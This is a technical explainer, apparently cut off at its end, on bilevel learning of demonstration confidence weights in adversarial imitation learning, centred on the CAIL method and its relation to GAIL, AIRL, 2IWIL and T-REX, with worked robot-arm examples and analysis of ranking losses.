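# Bilevel learning of demonstration confidence in adversarial imitation

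## Imitation from demonstrations of mixed quality

Imitation learning trains an agent from recordings of someone doing a task. It suits tasks that are easier to show than to specify. For example, a person can steer a robot arm around an obstacle without being able to write a formula that scores every movement. Each recording, called a demonstration or trajectory, is a sequence of states (such as the positions of the arm and the obstacle) and the actions the demonstrator took in them.

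Most imitation methods assume that the demonstrator is an expert, but large collections of recordings rarely fit that assumption. In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) give the example of driving data from electric vehicles, whose drivers differ widely in skill, and warn that an agent that treats them all as experts may behave unsafely. Bilevel learning of demonstration confidence is one response to this problem. It gives each piece of demonstration a confidence weight, a number that sets how much the piece counts in imitation, and learns the weights together with the agent's behaviour. An inner objective trains the agent to imitate, while an outer objective adjusts the weights by comparing the result with a few demonstrations whose order of quality is known. The main method of this kind is Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning (CAIL), which Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2021)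 presented in *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality*.

### Policies, returns and occupancy measures

In one of the CAIL experiments, a robot arm must pick up a bottle, carry it past an obstacle and set it on a platform. The best demonstrations take the shortest safe path. Others make a detour, miss the platform or hit the obstacle. The task's real reward, which the learner never receives, includes a small penalty at every step for the arm's speed and the bottle's distance from the platform. If the arm drops the bottle or moves the obstacle, it loses 2,000 points and the attempt ends.

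A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. The true return of a trajectory is the discounted sum of the real reward along it, $\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In a hypothetical example, the learner receives recordings of a short path, a detour and a collision, but isn't told that their true returns are −40, −120 and −2,100.

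A policy also determines which situations the arm gets into. The occupancy measure records this:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,\Pr{}_{\pi}\big[\text{the arm is in } s \text{ and takes } a \text{ at step } t\big],$$

where $\Pr_\pi$ is the probability when the arm follows $\pi$. The measure is the expected number of discounted visits to each state-action pair, and multiplying it by $1-\gamma$ turns it into an ordinary probability distribution. Adversarial imitation relies on two of its properties, both of which Ho and Ermon (2016) set out in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*. No two policies have the same occupancy measure, so an agent that reproduces a demonstrator's occupancy measure has reproduced the demonstrator's policy. And the expected return is a plain weighted sum, $\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)R(s,a)$.

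### A discriminator in place of a reward

Behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation, uses supervised learning to predict the demonstrator's action from the state. As Zare, Kebria and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Survey of Imitation Learning*, the agent's own errors carry it into states that the demonstrations do not cover, where it has not learned how to recover. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that explains the demonstrations, then trains a policy on it by trial and error. This gives the agent practice at recovering from mistakes, but it takes a lot of computation, and infinitely many reward functions can explain the same policy.

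Ho and Ermon's method, known as GAIL, skips the explicit search for a reward. It trains two networks against each other. The discriminator $D(s,a)$ is a classifier that receives state-action pairs from the demonstrations and from the policy, and outputs the probability that a pair came from a demonstration. (Ho and Ermon label the classes the other way round; CAIL follows the convention used here.) The two networks play the game

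$$\min_\pi \max_D\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{demos}}[\log D(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log(1-D(s,a))].$$

In each round of training, the current policy runs in the environment to produce new trajectories, a gradient step improves the discriminator's classification, and a reinforcement learning step then moves the policy toward state-action pairs that the discriminator classifies as demonstrations. If the discriminator is flexible enough, its best score measures the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, which is zero only when they are equal. The optimal policy therefore visits the same state-action pairs as the demonstrators, and as often as they did.

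GAIL needs few demonstrations but many environment steps. On most of Ho and Ermon's physics-based control tasks, it almost always reached at least 70% of expert performance, even with small datasets, but it took a comparable number of environment steps to training the expert policies on the real reward.

The discriminator that remains at the end is of little further use. Once the policy matches the demonstrations, no classifier can beat a coin toss, and $D$ equals 0.5 everywhere. For Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, this made GAIL's discriminator unsuitable as a reward. Their method, AIRL, gives the discriminator a fixed form:

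$$D(s,a) = \frac{\exp f(s,a)}{\exp f(s,a)+\pi(a|s)}.$$

The formula takes the policy's action probability as known, so the network learns only $f$. AIRL then trains the policy on the reward $\log D-\log(1-D)$. Substituting the formula for $D$ gives $f(s,a)-\log\pi(a|s)$, which is $f$ plus a bonus for keeping the policy random. At the optimum $D$ is still 0.5, but $f$ now equals the logarithm of the demonstrator's action probabilities, so it still distinguishes actions the demonstrator favoured from those the demonstrator avoided.

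Fu and colleagues split $f$ into a reward term and a shaping term, $f = g(s,a)+\gamma h(s')-h(s)$, where $s'$ is the next state. Adding such a shaping term to a reward never changes which policy is optimal, so $h$ can absorb the shaping and leave $g$ as an estimate of the reward itself. They prove that $g$ equals the true reward up to a constant if the environment is deterministic, its transitions satisfy a technical condition, and both the true reward and $g$ depend only on the state. The proof also assumes that the demonstrations come from an optimal policy. That assumption fails when the demonstrations are of mixed quality, and the learned reward then reflects the mixture the discriminator was trained on.

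### Why equal weights reproduce the average

What happens when GAIL or AIRL receives the short path, the detour and the collision in equal shares? Ho and Ermon describe the set of valid occupancy measures by linear constraints, which implies that any weighted average of valid occupancy measures is itself valid. Some policy therefore exists whose occupancy measure is exactly the blend of the three demonstrators', and with ample data the adversarial game leads to it. Because the expected return is a weighted sum over occupancy, the return of that policy is the average of the demonstrators' returns:

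$$\rho_{\text{mix}}=\sum_k w_k\rho_k \quad\Longrightarrow\quad J(\pi_{\text{mix}})=\sum_k w_k J(\pi_k),$$

where $w_k$ is the share of demonstrator $k$ and $J$ the expected true return. In the example the result is (−40 − 120 − 2,100)/3, or about −753. The average is worse than two of the three demonstrators, because a single kind of failure dominates it.

At the start, where all three recordings overlap, the blended policy chooses each opening move a third of the time. Further along the collision course, only one demonstrator supplies any data, so the policy copies that demonstrator and hits the obstacle. AIRL's reward does not help the policy avoid this, because all three opening moves have the same probability under the mixture at the starting state, so $f$ gives them the same value.

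In practice the shares are also somewhat accidental. Implementations usually pool state-action pairs, so a 400-step detour contributes twice as many as a short 200-step path.

Zhang and colleagues saw a similar effect in Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, after they removed all the optimal demonstrations. AIRL's return first rose and then fell. They attribute the rise to the good transitions in the data and the fall to convergence toward the average return of all the demonstrations. The curve is consistent with convergence to that average, although an unstable adversarial run could produce a similar shape.

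According to *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026), the RoboMimic study of robot manipulation found that removing the lowest-quality demonstrations from a dataset by several people can improve the policy significantly. But this requires knowing which demonstrations are poor, and it also discards the good parts they often contain. For example, a robot arm may grasp a bottle perfectly before a collision. Weighting individual state-action pairs can keep the grasp and discount the rest. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) takes this approach, deriving its weights from the demonstrators' retries to suppress local mistakes within a demonstration.

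### Confidence weights from numeric labels

The clearest account of what the weights should be comes from Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*. They model the pooled data as a mixture. A share $\alpha$ of the state-action pairs comes from an optimal policy and the rest from worse ones:

$$p(s,a)=\alpha\,p_{\text{opt}}(s,a)+(1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{non}}(s,a).$$

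The confidence $r(s,a)$ is the probability that a given pair came from the optimal policy. Bayes' rule then recovers the distribution that the learner ought to imitate:

$$p_{\text{opt}}(s,a)=\frac{r(s,a)}{\alpha}\,p(s,a).$$

Weighting each pair by $r/\alpha$ thus gives the mixed data the same distribution as expert data. If a third of the arm's data is optimal, a pair that occurs only on the short path has confidence 1 and weight 3, while a pair just before the collision has confidence 0 and weight 0. A pair at the start, equally common in all three recordings, has confidence 1/3 and weight 1, which leaves it unchanged. The weights average to 1 over the data.

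Wu and colleagues assume that a small part of the data has numeric confidence labels, and they propose two ways to use them. The first, 2IWIL (two-step importance weighting imitation learning), trains a classifier on labelled and unlabelled pairs together, uses it to predict confidence for the unlabelled ones, and then runs GAIL with the weights $r/\alpha$. Errors in the first step carry over into the second. The second method, IC-GAIL, avoids the separate prediction step. Its discriminator compares the raw demonstrations with a mixture of the policy's behaviour, in share $\alpha$, and non-optimal behaviour, which comes from the labelled pairs weighted in proportion to $1-r$. Because the non-optimal part is the same on both sides, the mixture matches the demonstrations only if the policy matches the optimal one. Learning is slower because the policy's behaviour makes up only a fraction $\alpha$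 of the mixture, so Wu and colleagues raised that fraction to 0.7 in their experiments, which introduced some bias.

They tested both methods on simulated locomotion tasks, using equal amounts of data from one optimal and two half-trained policies, with 20% of the data labelled. Both methods did far better than plain GAIL on the same mixture, and IC-GAIL came close to the optimal policy on four tasks. They also compared GAIL with and without weights on only the labelled pairs, which isolates the effect of the weights. The weights improved performance on every task, though there was too little data to reach optimal performance.

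In these experiments, a classifier trained in advance on the demonstration data, rather than people, produced the labels. Wu and colleagues added random noise to the labels on the Ant task and found both methods robust to it. But independent noise partly cancels over many pairs, unlike the error from a rater who consistently scores too low.

### From numbers to rankings

To get a confidence value from people, Wu and colleagues suggest asking several of them whether a piece of behaviour is optimal and using the share who say yes, or asking one person for a score between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.1. Zhang and colleagues object that such scores depend on the rater's temperament, because a cautious person gives the same demonstration a lower score than an optimist does. Scoring also takes more knowledge than ranking. To rank the arm's recordings, a rater only has to see that the short path is better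 than the detour and the detour is better than the collision, but to score them, the rater must also judge how large each gap is.

Evidence from outside robotics supports the preference for comparisons. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) ran seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, with 100 people per task. Some participants gave numbers, and others chose the larger of two items. The researchers then converted the numbers into comparisons to judge both groups alike. Direct comparisons contained fewer errors in all seven tasks. The error rate was 17% for direct comparisons and 46% for converted numbers when people estimated distances between cities, and 13% and 17% when they estimated ages from photographs. Comparing also took less time in every task, though part of the difference may arise because a pair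 needs only one comparison but two scores. None of the tasks involved watching a robot, and each comparison yields a single bit of information, so a noisy comparison can still be less informative than a good score.

Some methods do not use human labels. In *Learning to Weight Imperfect Demonstrations*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) compute the weights from GAIL's own discriminator and policy because they consider confidence scores and preferences hard and expensive to collect. Others infer quality from differences between demonstrators. Pan and colleagues take this second approach, but still need at least one query to an expert, because a purely statistical separation of the data into two groups does not show which group is the good one. A little outside information about quality seems hard to avoid, and a short ranking is an easy way to provide it.

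A ranking cannot be used directly in the formula $r/\alpha$, however, because it contains no numbers. To run 2IWIL and IC-GAIL for comparison, Zhang and colleagues converted rankings to confidences by giving the best demonstration 1, the worst 0, and spacing the rest evenly in between. They attribute the weak results to the even spacing, since neighbours in a ranking may be nearly equal or far apart in quality. In the arm example, even spacing would put the detour's confidence halfway between those of the short path and the collision, although its return is within 80 points of the short path's and almost 2,000 from the collision's.

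### Two nested problems

The alternative is to treat the weights as unknowns and search for values under which imitation turns out well. That makes the task a bilevel optimization problem, in which one optimization contains another. The upper level chooses some variables; the lower level takes those as given and solves its own problem; the upper level is then judged by the lower level's solution. With $\beta$ for the confidence weights and $\theta$ for the parameters of the discriminator and the policy,

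$$\min_{\beta}\; L_{\text{out}}\big(\theta^*(\beta)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta^*(\beta)\in\arg\min_{\theta} L_{\text{in}}(\theta,\beta).$$

Here $L_{\text{in}}$ is the inner loss, which is the weighted imitation loss, and $L_{\text{out}}$ is the outer loss, which measures the quality of the trained result. The weights affect the outer loss only through their effect on training.

*Bilevel gradient methods and the Morse parametric qualification condition* (2025) lists hyperparameter tuning and meta-learning among the uses of bilevel optimization. In hyperparameter tuning, the lower level fits a model to training data under a given setting, such as the strength of a penalty on large parameters, and the upper level picks the setting whose fitted model performs best on held-out data. Confidence weights resemble a very long list of such settings, one for each state-action pair.

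The formula uses "$\in$" because the lower level may have several equally good solutions for the same $\beta$. *A Review of Bilevel Optimization* (2025) points out that the problem is then not fully defined until some rule determines which solution the upper level receives. Neural networks normally have many such solutions. Adversarial imitation adds another complication, because its inner problem is a contest between two networks with different losses, and the single $\arg\min$ is shorthand for the outcome of that contest.

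CAIL applied this scheme to weights for imitation. It uses AIRL for the inner problem because AIRL yields a learned reward, and its outer loss measures whether that reward puts the ranked demonstrations in their true order. CAIL uses rankings to decide which parts of the demonstrations to imitate, whereas earlier methods used them to fit a reward function directly. In the main experiments, Zhang and colleagues ranked ten of the 200 demonstrations (5%). On Reacher, a simulated two-link arm, each demonstration lasts 50 steps, so the order of those ten had to guide the weights of 10,000 state-action pairs.

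## Defining the two objectives

Those 10,000 weights are the values of a single function. CAIL gives each state-action pair a real number $\beta(s,a)$, its confidence weight, and multiplies the distribution of the demonstrations by it:

$$p_{\text{new}}(s,a)=\beta(s,a)\,p_d(s,a),$$

where $p_d$ is the distribution of state-action pairs in the pooled demonstrations. A pair with weight 2 counts as much as two copies of itself would, and a pair with weight 0 drops out.

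### The ideal weights and their substitute

Zhang and colleagues define the best weights by the policy that results from them. If $\pi_{\text{new}}$ is the policy with the distribution $p_{\text{new}}$, and $J$ is again the expected true return, the ideal weights are

$$\beta^*=\arg\max_{\beta}\,J(\pi_{\text{new}}).$$

The learner cannot solve this problem because it has no access to the true reward. CAIL therefore replaces it with a nested problem that has an inner and an outer loss, where the inner loss is an average over the weighted data $\beta p_d$. The weights that minimize the outer loss are the estimate of $\beta^*$. This estimate is good only to the extent that a low outer loss corresponds to a high true return, which the formulation does not guarantee.

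Ideal weights can produce a policy that is better than any single demonstration. Suppose one recording of the arm loses 10 points on a quick grasp and then 90 on a long detour, while another loses 30 on a clumsy grasp and then 30 on the short path. Their returns are −100 and −60. Both recordings reach the same state just after the grasp, so weights that keep the quick grasp and the short path lead to a policy with a return of −40. Real recordings almost never pass through exactly the same state, so in practice this depends on the networks producing similar outputs for nearby states.

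Weights cannot add behaviour that the data lacks. Where $p_d$ is zero, the product is zero whatever the weight. If every recording passes the obstacle on the left, no weighting will reveal a shorter route on the right. Zhang and colleagues accept this limit and require the dataset to contain some useful behaviour. They also require the demonstrator and the learner to have the same dynamics, meaning the same action has the same effect for both.

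### Weighted data that no policy can produce

The definition of $\beta^*$ assumes that some policy has the distribution $p_{\text{new}}$. For most choices of $\beta$, none does. Ho and Ermon give the condition that every valid occupancy measure satisfies in each state $s$:

$$v(s)=p_0(s)+\gamma\sum_{x,u}\rho(x,u)\,\Pr(s\mid x,u),$$

where $v(s)$ is the total of $\rho$ over all actions in $s$, $p_0(s)$ is the probability of starting in $s$, and $\Pr(s\mid x,u)$ is the probability that action $u$ in state $x$ leads to $s$. In words, the discounted visits to a state equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals from other states. Suppose the arm always starts at A and moves through B to C, where the attempt ends. With $\gamma=0.9$, its visits are 1, 0.9 and 0.81. A weight of 2 on B alone raises the middle number to 1.8, but the arm cannot be at B twice as often without also passing through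 A twice as often.

Without this condition, $\beta^*$ would put all the weight on the one recorded pair with the highest reward, such as a moment when the bottle is already at the platform. That answer would be useless because the arm can't start there. The condition makes the ideal weights describe the best policy that uses only recorded state-action pairs.

CAIL does not enforce the condition. If no policy can reproduce the weighted data, adversarial training can at best find one that matches it as closely as the environment allows, and that policy's return may differ from the return implied by the weights. The weights $r/\alpha$ that Wu and colleagues use avoid this problem because they produce the distribution of an actual policy.

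Accurate weights don't guarantee a good policy in other designs either. Pan and colleagues estimate the probability that each pair is optimal and train the policy on a reward that rises with this probability. They warn that even with exact probabilities, the policy may concentrate on a few pairs with high rewards instead of reproducing the optimal behaviour as a whole. CAIL is less exposed to this risk because its policy has to match the entire weighted distribution.

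### The inner losses

CAIL's inner problem is AIRL with weights. The discriminator minimizes

$$L^{D}_{\text{in}}=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\beta p_d}\big[-\log D(s,a)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\pi}\big[-\log(1-D(s,a))\big].$$

The weights appear only in the first term, which covers the demonstrations. Their effect on the policy is easiest to see for a discriminator that has fully converged while the policy stands still. Its output is then

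$$D=\frac{\beta p_d}{\beta p_d+p_\pi},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \log D-\log(1-D)=\log\frac{p_d}{p_\pi}+\log\beta,$$

where $p_\pi$ is the policy's own distribution of state-action pairs. The left side of the second equation is the reward on which AIRL trains the policy. A weight of 3 therefore adds 1.10 to the reward for a pair, and a weight of 0.1 subtracts 2.30. The policy has no other contact with the weights.

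The policy loss needs care, because its printed form has the wrong sign. Zhang and colleagues write

$$L^{G}_{\text{in}}=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\pi}\big[\log D(s,a)-\log(1-D(s,a))\big]$$

and state that the policy minimizes it. AIRL's policy maximizes this same expression. Minimizing it would drive the policy away from the demonstrations, so a working implementation has to minimize $\log(1-D)-\log D$ instead. The AIRL paper contains a similar slip. In their background section, Fu and colleagues print the reward for whole trajectories with its sign reversed, although their algorithm and their derivation have it right.

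### An outer loss on fixed recordings

The outer loss starts from a score for each ranked demonstration $\xi_i$, which is the learned reward summed along the recording:

$$\eta'_i=\sum_t\gamma^t R'_{\theta_D}(s_t,a_t).$$

Here $\theta_D$ stands for the parameters of the discriminator, from which CAIL reads off the learned reward $R'$. The loss then adds up a penalty $\text{RK}$ over all pairs of ranked demonstrations:

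$$L_{\text{out}}(\theta_D)=\sum_i\sum_{j>i}\text{RK}(z_{ij}),\qquad z_{ij}=y_{ij}\,(\eta'_i-\eta'_j).$$

Ten ranked demonstrations give 45 pairs. For each pair, the label $y_{ij}$ is 1 if demonstration $i$ has the higher true return and −1 otherwise, so $z_{ij}$ is positive when the scores put the pair in the right order. Pairs with equal true returns also get the label −1, which makes the loss lower when the demonstration later in the list scores higher, so leaving these pairs out is safer.

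These formulas don't include the policy's trajectories. The recordings are fixed before training starts, and only the discriminator's parameters change their scores. The policy influences the outer loss indirectly, by supplying the examples that the discriminator learns to tell apart from demonstrations. According to the caption of the overview figure in the CAIL paper, the updated model generates new trajectories, which the outer loss then evaluates, but the equations don't include this step. A low outer loss therefore shows that the learned reward sorts a few old recordings correctly, which is weaker evidence than a test of what the policy does.

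Some newer bilevel methods do evaluate the policy's behaviour. *MimicX* (2026), a method for training humanoid robots to follow recorded motions, starts from one checkpoint and trains several candidate policies with different objectives and curricula. It gives each candidate the same number of updates, then runs the resulting policies and chooses among them based on their behaviour. The method in *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) learns a reward function in the outer problem from preferences between short segments of the current policy's behaviour, so it needs new comparisons as the policy changes. CAIL needs one ranking, made before training, and Zhang and colleagues rule out methods with interactive feedback because such methods do not fit an offline setting.

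Zhang and colleagues do not specify which part of AIRL's discriminator serves as $R'$. The candidates are the network output $f$, its reward term $g$, and the policy's training reward $\log D-\log(1-D)$. The last would be a poor choice. Once the policy matches the weighted data, $D$ is 0.5 everywhere and this reward is 0 for every state-action pair, so all the ranked demonstrations would tie regardless of the weights. The other two, $f$ and $g$, measure different things.

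### What the score measures

The advantage of an action is the expected return from taking that action and then behaving optimally, minus the expected return from behaving optimally from the start. The best action in a state has advantage 0, and every worse action has a negative advantage. Fu and colleagues show that with an optimal demonstrator and a converged discriminator, $f$ equals the advantage. In their tests on small random tasks with 16 states, AIRL recovered the true reward when the learned reward could depend only on the state, but it recovered an advantage function when the learned reward could also depend on the action, as in CAIL's notation.

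Suppose, then, that $R'$ is an advantage function and that each action has a single possible outcome. Let $V(s)$ be the best return available from state $s$. Each step of a recording contributes $R_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$, where $R_t$ is the real reward. In the discounted sum, the value that one step adds for its next state cancels against the value that the following step subtracts. Over $N$ steps, what remains is

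$$\eta'=\underbrace{\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^tR_t}_{\text{true return}}-V(s_0)+\gamma^N V(s_N).$$

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, derive the same cancellation without discounting. The score is the negative of what they call regret, the amount by which a recording falls short of optimal behaviour. If all recordings start in the same state and end where no further reward is available, the last two terms are the same for all of them, so sorting by score gives the same order as sorting by true return.

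This agreement can fail when demonstrations have different starting points. Suppose one demonstration begins from a difficult start, where the best possible return is −60, and gets −70. Another begins from an easy start, where the best possible return is −30, and gets −50. The second has the higher true return, but its score is −20 and the first's is −10, so the first ranks higher. An exact advantage function would then incur an outer loss of 10, and the gradient would move the weights away from a correct solution. In CAIL's simulated arm task, the bottle and the target change position by at most 0.05 along either axis between attempts, while the distance between them is about 0.5. The problem is probably small there, except for demonstrations of nearly equal quality.

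The end state matters most in short recordings. With $\gamma=0.99$, the factor $\gamma^N$ is about 0.61 after the 50 steps of a Reacher demonstration but only 0.00004 after 1,000 steps. If two Reacher recordings have the same return, the one that stops closer to the target gets the higher score.

This is an error if the ranking follows the recording's true return, as CAIL assumes, but people who rank recordings may also consider the end state. Knox and colleagues illustrate this with two clips of a speeding car. In one, the car is about to hit a wall but has not yet lost any points, while in the other, it has just escaped a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher sum of rewards, but most people would presumably prefer the second. In the researchers' grid-world experiment, regret predicted people's preferences better than the sum of rewards did.

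A poor decision can bring a high return by chance, as when someone buys a lottery ticket that wins. A true advantage function would still give the purchase a low score because it averages over possible outcomes. AIRL's $f$ with a shaping term uses the next state that actually occurred, so it is a single-sample estimate of the advantage and is still affected by luck.

If the designer uses $g$ instead of $f$, the value terms disappear, but AIRL determines $g$ only up to a constant, and adding a positive constant to every step favours longer recordings. With $\gamma=0.99$, adding 0.1 to every step raises the score of a 400-step detour by 1.16 more than that of a 200-step path. This doesn't affect the ranking on Reacher, where all the demonstrations have the same length, but it can reverse the order of two demonstrations with similar scores on Ant and the arm tasks, where lengths can vary.

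The same learned reward also has to train the policy. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) proves that using an exact advantage function as the reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. An approximate one may change it. If the best action in some state no longer has a value of exactly 0, the outcome depends on loops, which are stretches of behaviour that return to their starting state. If the total reward in a loop is positive, for example, an agent can gain more by circling than by finishing the task.

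This assumes an optimal demonstrator, but CAIL is meant for cases without one. When the weighted data is of mixed quality, a converged $f$ equals $\log\pi_{\text{new}}(a|s)$, the log-probability that the weighted policy assigns to the recorded action. The score then measures how likely the policy is to act as the demonstrator did, and a low outer loss means that the policy is more likely to reproduce the better demonstrations than the worse ones.

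### The smoothed ranking loss

The penalty for a single pair is a hinge, a function that is zero on one side of a threshold and rises in a straight line on the other. Zhang and colleagues place the threshold at zero, so a correct order is enough and the size of the gap does not matter. They also round off the corner, because their convergence theorems require a smooth loss:

$$\text{RK}(z)=\begin{cases}0 & z>\epsilon\\[2pt] (z-\epsilon)^2/(4\epsilon) & -\epsilon\le z\le\epsilon\\[2pt] -z & z<-\epsilon\end{cases}$$

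All the experiments use $\epsilon = 0.00001$. A pair in the right order by more than $\epsilon$ has zero loss and zero gradient. A tie has a loss of $\epsilon/4$, or 0.0000025, and a slope of −0.5. A pair reversed by 0.08 has a loss of 0.08 and a slope of −1. The slope changes from −1 to 0 across the rounded part of the loss, which is only 0.00002 wide.

This loss can reach zero while the policy is still poor, as the three arm recordings show. Suppose each recording has a single weight and the scores are the log-probabilities just described. The recordings differ in probability only at the opening move, so with equal weights each has a score of $\log(1/3)$, or −1.10, and all three pairs tie. The slope at a tie isn't zero, so the gradient raises the weight of the short path and lowers that of the collision. Once the shares are 35%, 33% and 32%, the scores are −1.05, −1.11 and −1.14. Every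 pair is then in the correct order by far more than $\epsilon$, so the loss is exactly 0 and the weights stop changing. The policy still heads for the obstacle in 32% of its attempts, and its expected return has risen only from −753 to −726.

In a real run, the discriminator keeps changing as the policy changes, which can put a pair back in the wrong order and restart the updates. But once a pair is in the correct order, the loss has no term that pushes the weights further, toward values that exclude the collision.

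For wrongly ordered pairs, the slope stays at −1 however large the error is, so a pair reversed by 80 produces no larger a gradient than a pair reversed by 0.08. Gradients from different pairs can also cancel. If the scores of three demonstrations are in exactly the reverse of the true order, a gradient step raises the best demonstration's score and lowers the worst one's, but leaves the middle one's unchanged because the upward and downward gradients on it are equal.

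The loss value is hard to interpret on its own. Ten demonstrations with identical scores have a total loss of about 0.0001, which appears as zero in a training log that rounds to three decimals and can look like success. Recording the share of correctly ordered pairs and the typical gap between scores makes the loss easier to interpret.

### Choosing the level of the weights

CAIL learns one weight per state-action pair, but the same two objectives also work with one weight per trajectory or per demonstrator. On Reacher, where the data comes from five policies, these options require learning 10,000, 200 and 5 weights, respectively.

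Weighting each pair individually can separate the good and bad parts of a recording, but far more weights must then be learned from the ranking. The ten ranked demonstrations provide at most 45 comparisons, and 95% of the weights belong to unranked recordings. Those weights affect the outer loss only by changing the discriminator, which changes the scores of the ten ranked demonstrations.

Coarser weights also have a theoretical advantage. An average of valid occupancy measures is valid, so using one weight per demonstrator always produces a weighted dataset that some policy can reproduce. Using one weight per trajectory also guarantees this in a deterministic environment, but in a random one it can favour trajectories with lucky outcomes, which no policy can reproduce reliably.

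Pan and colleagues estimate both an overall level of expertise for each demonstrator and an optimality score for each pair. They set a demonstrator's expertise to the share of their pairs that score above 0.5. A skilled driver's occasional mistake can therefore still receive a low score. CAIL could do something similar, for example by multiplying a weight for each demonstrator by a correction for each pair.

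### Fixing the scale

The overall size of the weights needs fixing too. Doubling every weight would leave the relative importance of the demonstrations unchanged but give them twice the influence in the discriminator's loss, which adds $\log 2$ to the reward for every pair. The *Appendix of Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality* (2021) gives CAIL's solution. The implementation divides each weight by the average over all $n$ recorded pairs:

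$$\tilde\beta(s,a)=\frac{n\,\beta(s,a)}{\sum_{(s,a)}\beta(s,a)}.$$

The normalized weights have mean 1. For example, raw weights of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 on three equally long recordings become 1.5, 1.33 and 0.17. Wu and colleagues' weights $r/\alpha$ have the same scale. Because the mean is fixed, lowering one weight raises all the others.

CAIL allows $\beta$ to be any real number, so weights can be negative even after normalization. A negative weight reverses the sign of a demonstrated state-action pair's term in the discriminator loss. The discriminator can then lower its loss without limit by pushing $D$ toward 0 on that pair. Clipping the weights at zero or passing them through a positive-valued function prevents this.

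### Hinge or logistic loss

The main alternative to the hinge is the logistic loss, which penalizes each pair by $\log(1+e^{-z})$. It comes from the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, in which the probability that one item beats another depends on the difference between their scores. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo et al., 2019) uses this loss in T-REX, a method that fits a reward function directly to ranked demonstrations.

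| Signed gap $z$ | Smoothed hinge: cost | Smoothed hinge: slope | Logistic: cost | Logistic: slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (correct) | 0 | 0 | 0.007 | −0.007 |
| 0.08 (correct) | 0 | 0 | 0.654 | −0.480 |
| 0 (tie) | 0.0000025 | −0.5 | 0.693 | −0.5 |
| −0.08 (reversed) | 0.08 | −1 | 0.734 | −0.520 |
| −5 (reversed) | 5 | −1 | 5.007 | −0.993 |

The logistic and hinge losses treat large errors almost identically but differ near zero. The logistic loss keeps widening a small gap that is already correct. It also penalizes ties much more, so ten tied demonstrations would give a loss of about 31, compared with 0.0001 under the hinge. In the arm example, the logistic loss would continue to shift weight from the collision to the short path long after the hinge had stopped. A hinge with a positive margin penalizes any gap smaller than a chosen size, so it has a similar effect up to that size.

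The scale of the learned reward matters under both alternatives. The logistic loss is near zero for a gap of 5 but not for a gap of 0.08, so the designer has to set a temperature, which determines how large a gap counts as clear. Knox and colleagues noted in 2022 that the temperature is usually redundant, because a learned reward can grow or shrink to compensate, except when another loss also depends on the reward's scale. CAIL is close to that exception because the discriminator's classification task ties $f$ to log-probabilities. The temperature therefore becomes another setting to tune, which the zero-margin hinge avoids.

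The length of the compared recordings matters for the same reason. Scores summed over hundreds of steps can differ so much that the logistic loss is nearly flat for every correctly ordered pair. Brown and colleagues compare shorter segments. In their simulated locomotion tasks, they drew 5,000 random pairs of 50-step segments from as few as nine ranked trajectories and gave each segment the rank of its source. This supplies many more comparisons, but some of the labels are wrong because a good demonstration can contain a bad stretch. These errors would matter more in CAIL than in T-REX, because CAIL weights each state-action pair in order to find the bad stretches inside good demonstrations.

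## Computing the weight update

The confidence weights affect the outer loss only through training, so its direct gradient with respect to them is zero. Lorraine, Vicol and Duvenaud (2019), in *Optimizing Millions of Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation*, call such problems "pure-response". A gradient method therefore has to estimate how changing the weights would change the trained parameters. In each iteration, CAIL does this by first training the discriminator on a trial basis with the current weights. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the resulting outer loss, discards the trial training, and trains again with the new weights.

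### The full nested loop

Zhang and colleagues first write the method with both rounds of training run to convergence. Let $\theta_\tau$ and $\beta_\tau$ be the parameters and weights at iteration $\tau$. The pseudo-update starts from $\theta'_0=\theta_\tau$ and repeats

$$\theta'_{t+1}=\theta'_t-\mu\nabla_{\theta'}L_{\text{in}}(\theta'_t,\beta_\tau)$$

until $\theta'$ settles, where $\mu$ is the learning rate of the networks. The weights stay fixed during this loop. They then take one gradient step of their own, with learning rate $\alpha$:

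$$\beta_{\tau+1}=\beta_\tau-\alpha\nabla_\beta L_{\text{out}}(\theta').$$

For the real update, CAIL goes back to $\theta_0=\theta_\tau$ and repeats

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\mu\nabla_\theta L_{\text{in}}(\theta_t,\beta_{\tau+1})$$

until convergence. The result is $\theta_{\tau+1}$. Both loops begin at the current parameters, which makes this a warm start.

The loops require a lot of computation. If each of the two needs 100 gradient steps per weight update, 1,000 updates take 200,000 steps. The gradient $\nabla_\beta L_{\text{out}}$ also has to pass backward through every step of the pseudo-update, so the parameters from each step must be kept in memory. Adversarial imitation also requires new environment runs, because the discriminator can't converge until the policy does.

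### The one-step version

In practice CAIL takes one gradient step in each loop:

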